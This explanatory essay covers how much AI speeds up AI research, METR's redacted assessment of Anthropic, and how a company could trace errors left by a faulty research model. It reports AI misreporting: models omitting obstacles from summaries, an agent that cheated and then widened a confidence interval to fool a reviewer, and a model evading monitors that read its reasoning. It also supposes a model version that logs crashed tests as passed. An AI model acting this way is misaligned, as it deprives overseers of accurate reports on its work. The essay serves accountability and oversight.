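Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several figures for how much of the company's work AI does:

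| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026 | Lines added to production code that its records attribute to Claude | Scripts and experimental code |
| Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Lines per engineer | Whether the extra lines were useful |
| Research staff produced about 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI | The median estimate of 130 employees in March 2026 | Any direct measure of output |

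The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its attribution records and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. That broader figure is more relevant to safety research, because a test like the one in the invented case is often a script.

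The eightfold increase is much weaker evidence about research. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became 8 times as fast, the whole job would speed up by only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8 times. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, makes a related argument that some METR colleagues dispute. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people now write code for tasks they would once have skipped, such as old clean-up jobs.

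Anthropic also expects the fourfold estimate to be somewhat too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that outsiders should run such surveys instead.

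Anthropic plans to regularly publish measures including the share of work that Claude "leads", which is 26%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). This share is compatible with the 80% figure, since a person can lead a project in which Claude writes every line. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power.

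OpenAI describes its progress in terms of the kinds of tasks its systems can do. In September, it announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026), a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a model. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how much staff use agents, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run.

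These are mostly measures of volume. They would not help someone find out who decided that a missing reply was a safe one.

### An alignment study that agents ran

The clearest published case of AI doing alignment research is a study Anthropic released in April 2026, in which Claude-based agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question is a small-scale version of the problem people may face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

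The study measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. On the invented scale, those results are scores of 64.6% and 79.4% respectively. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. They worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

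This result is impressive, but it compares unequal amounts of effort. Two people working 40 hours each would have spent 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells, possibly because agents that try many ideas against one fixed score will keep some that work only on that test.

Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role people played. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Counting only experiments would therefore credit the entire study to AI. But the rubric defined success, so if it rewarded the wrong thing, people would have made the study's most important mistake. Anyone who used the method to supervise a commercial model would also be making a new claim, that it works at that scale, and would be responsible for that claim.

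### Models' reports on their own work

When agents do the experiments, the people in charge often learn what happened from the agents' own summaries, which can leave out important things. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

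An omission like this could easily mislead a safety team. Suppose an agent is meant to send 500 dangerous requests to a new model, but the file with the 100 hardest is missing. It sends the other 400, gets 2 dangerous answers and reports "2 dangerous answers". This is true, but the reader will assume it covers all 500 requests. The simplest protection is an ordinary script that prints "400 of 500 requests sent" beside every result, so nobody has to rely on the agent to mention it.

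Some inaccurate reports look deliberate. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* describes a case from an Anthropic system card, a document that companies publish about a new model. An agent that had cheated on a task widened a confidence interval to make the result "look plausible" to a human reviewer. This is a single case, but it is concerning because reviewers usually take a wide interval as a sign of caution.

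OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also found that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a clean monitoring record isn't conclusive either.

Developers also use models to measure how good models are. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

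Anthropic also used a Claude model as the judge in a test of research judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during an investigation, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. The judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choices 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

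Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge didn't simply favour Claude, though it may still have had a smaller bias.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

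*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that details about AI systems and their risks come mostly from the companies that make them. In autumn 2026, METR tried to verify one important claim from inside Anthropic, about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

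METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

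METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit and everything else for 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Nobody can check the figure by rerunning the year without AI.

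That attribution matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

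In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

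In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader of the public report couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. The review is good evidence that outside access can correct a misleading impression even when the public statement is defensible as worded.

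The assessment is much less useful to people who want to check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed what it had seen but could not discuss.

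METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing more of it might have changed the conclusions. For example, METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress. This is one of its most worrying findings, but outsiders can't examine the details.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to soften its criticism, though in this case METR did report both the redactions and the dropped check.

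METR studied Anthropic's overall rate of progress, so its assessment can't show who produced any particular safety result. If one of Anthropic's safety tests turned out to be wrong, somebody would still have to trace the error through the company's own records.

### Tracing the work of a faulty model

A fault can go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes how Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier. A faulty research model could affect many more conclusions, because it might have written the tests, run them and summarised the results.

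Suppose agents made 1,000 contributions to a company's safety research in six months. Each contribution is a change to the code, a run of a test or a written conclusion, and each has a label with the exact model version. Somebody then discovers that version B often recorded a test as passed when the program had crashed. The company could proceed like this:

1. It searches the labels for version B and finds 120 contributions: 70 code changes, 40 test runs and 10 conclusions.
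2. It follows the links from those contributions to later work. Other versions ran 60 tests with code that B had changed, and 15 more conclusions relied on some of the affected tests. The list now has 195 items.
3. It checks the 70 code changes before anything else, because a fault there can spoil every later run. Nine of them contain the fault, and 20 of the 60 tests by other versions used them.
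4. It repairs the code and repeats those 20 tests and B's own 40. This saves 40 reruns compared with repeating all 100.
5. It reviews the 25 conclusions against the new results, then finds any release decisions that relied on conclusions that have changed. The people who made those decisions have to reconsider them, and may need to restrict a model that customers are already using.

The company can start from the labels, but without the links between code, tests and conclusions it would miss 75 of the 195 items, including conclusions that another model or a person had written in good faith.

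If the labels were missing from a random 100 of the 1,000 contributions, about 12 of those would be B's. The search would find the other 108, but the company would have to check all 100 unlabelled contributions to find the missing 12. Dates might reduce the number to check if B was in use for only a few weeks.

The problem can be worse when one version edits another's work. Suppose version C edited 30 of B's contributions, and the record keeps only the latest contributor. Those 30 are now labeled as C's, although B's mistake may still be in them. If C also made 300 contributions of its own, the company can't tell which of the 330 to check for B's mistake.

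| State of the records | Contributions to check at the start |
|---|---|
| Complete labels and edit history | 120 |
| Labels missing from 100 contributions | 208 |
| C's label has replaced B's on 30 contributions | 420 |

A person's edits can hide B's contribution in the same way. If the researcher rewrote one of B's conclusions, labeling it only "human" would remove it from the search, even though she had relied on B's claim that the test passed. This is another reason to keep the full edit history.

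The search widens further if B helped build its successor, C. For example, if B chose C's training examples, C might have learned to treat crashed tests as passed. The company would then have to test C for the same fault and, if C has it, add C's 300 contributions to the list. Anthropic raises a more general version of this concern, that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as they build later ones.

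### Confidentiality and outside access

The companies have a serious argument for keeping these records private. If AI development is dangerously fast, publishing the methods that speed it up could increase the danger. A safety test can lose its value if its questions become public and end up in later models' training data. Some tests also contain dangerous information.

The company that decides what is too sensitive to publish also benefits from looking safe. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's assessment. Outsiders can't check whether a redaction removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR's experience with the August risk report suggests that the public version of a finding can differ from the private one in important ways. In its review of the February report, METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about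 the risks from automated research.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions left out nothing important to METR's conclusions. That assessment was about the risk from AI agents inside the companies, and explaining that risk may require disclosing fewer trade secrets than explaining the speed of research.

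AI companies have several options between full publication and complete secrecy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewer could see what was withheld from the public. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also supported giving evaluators employee-like access. In July, METR set out what access independent researchers might need to investigate a model's behaviour after an incident.

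All of these depend on the company's consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened otherwise. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without necessarily making it public. Two less drastic options would be to let a neutral third party settle disputes over redactions, or to give each redaction an expiry date, since a method that would help competitors today may be common knowledge in two years.

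Outsiders may be able to trace errors without seeing a company's most valuable secrets. Before a release, an embedded evaluator could pick 10 of the company's safety claims at random and trace each one back to the code, the raw results and the person who approved it. If a fifth of all the claims lacked adequate support, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The evaluator could publish "8 of 10 claims traced" without revealing how the model was trained. The company would need to give the evaluator the hashes from a tamper-evident log beforehand, so that nobody could alter the records unnoticed after learning which claims had been picked.
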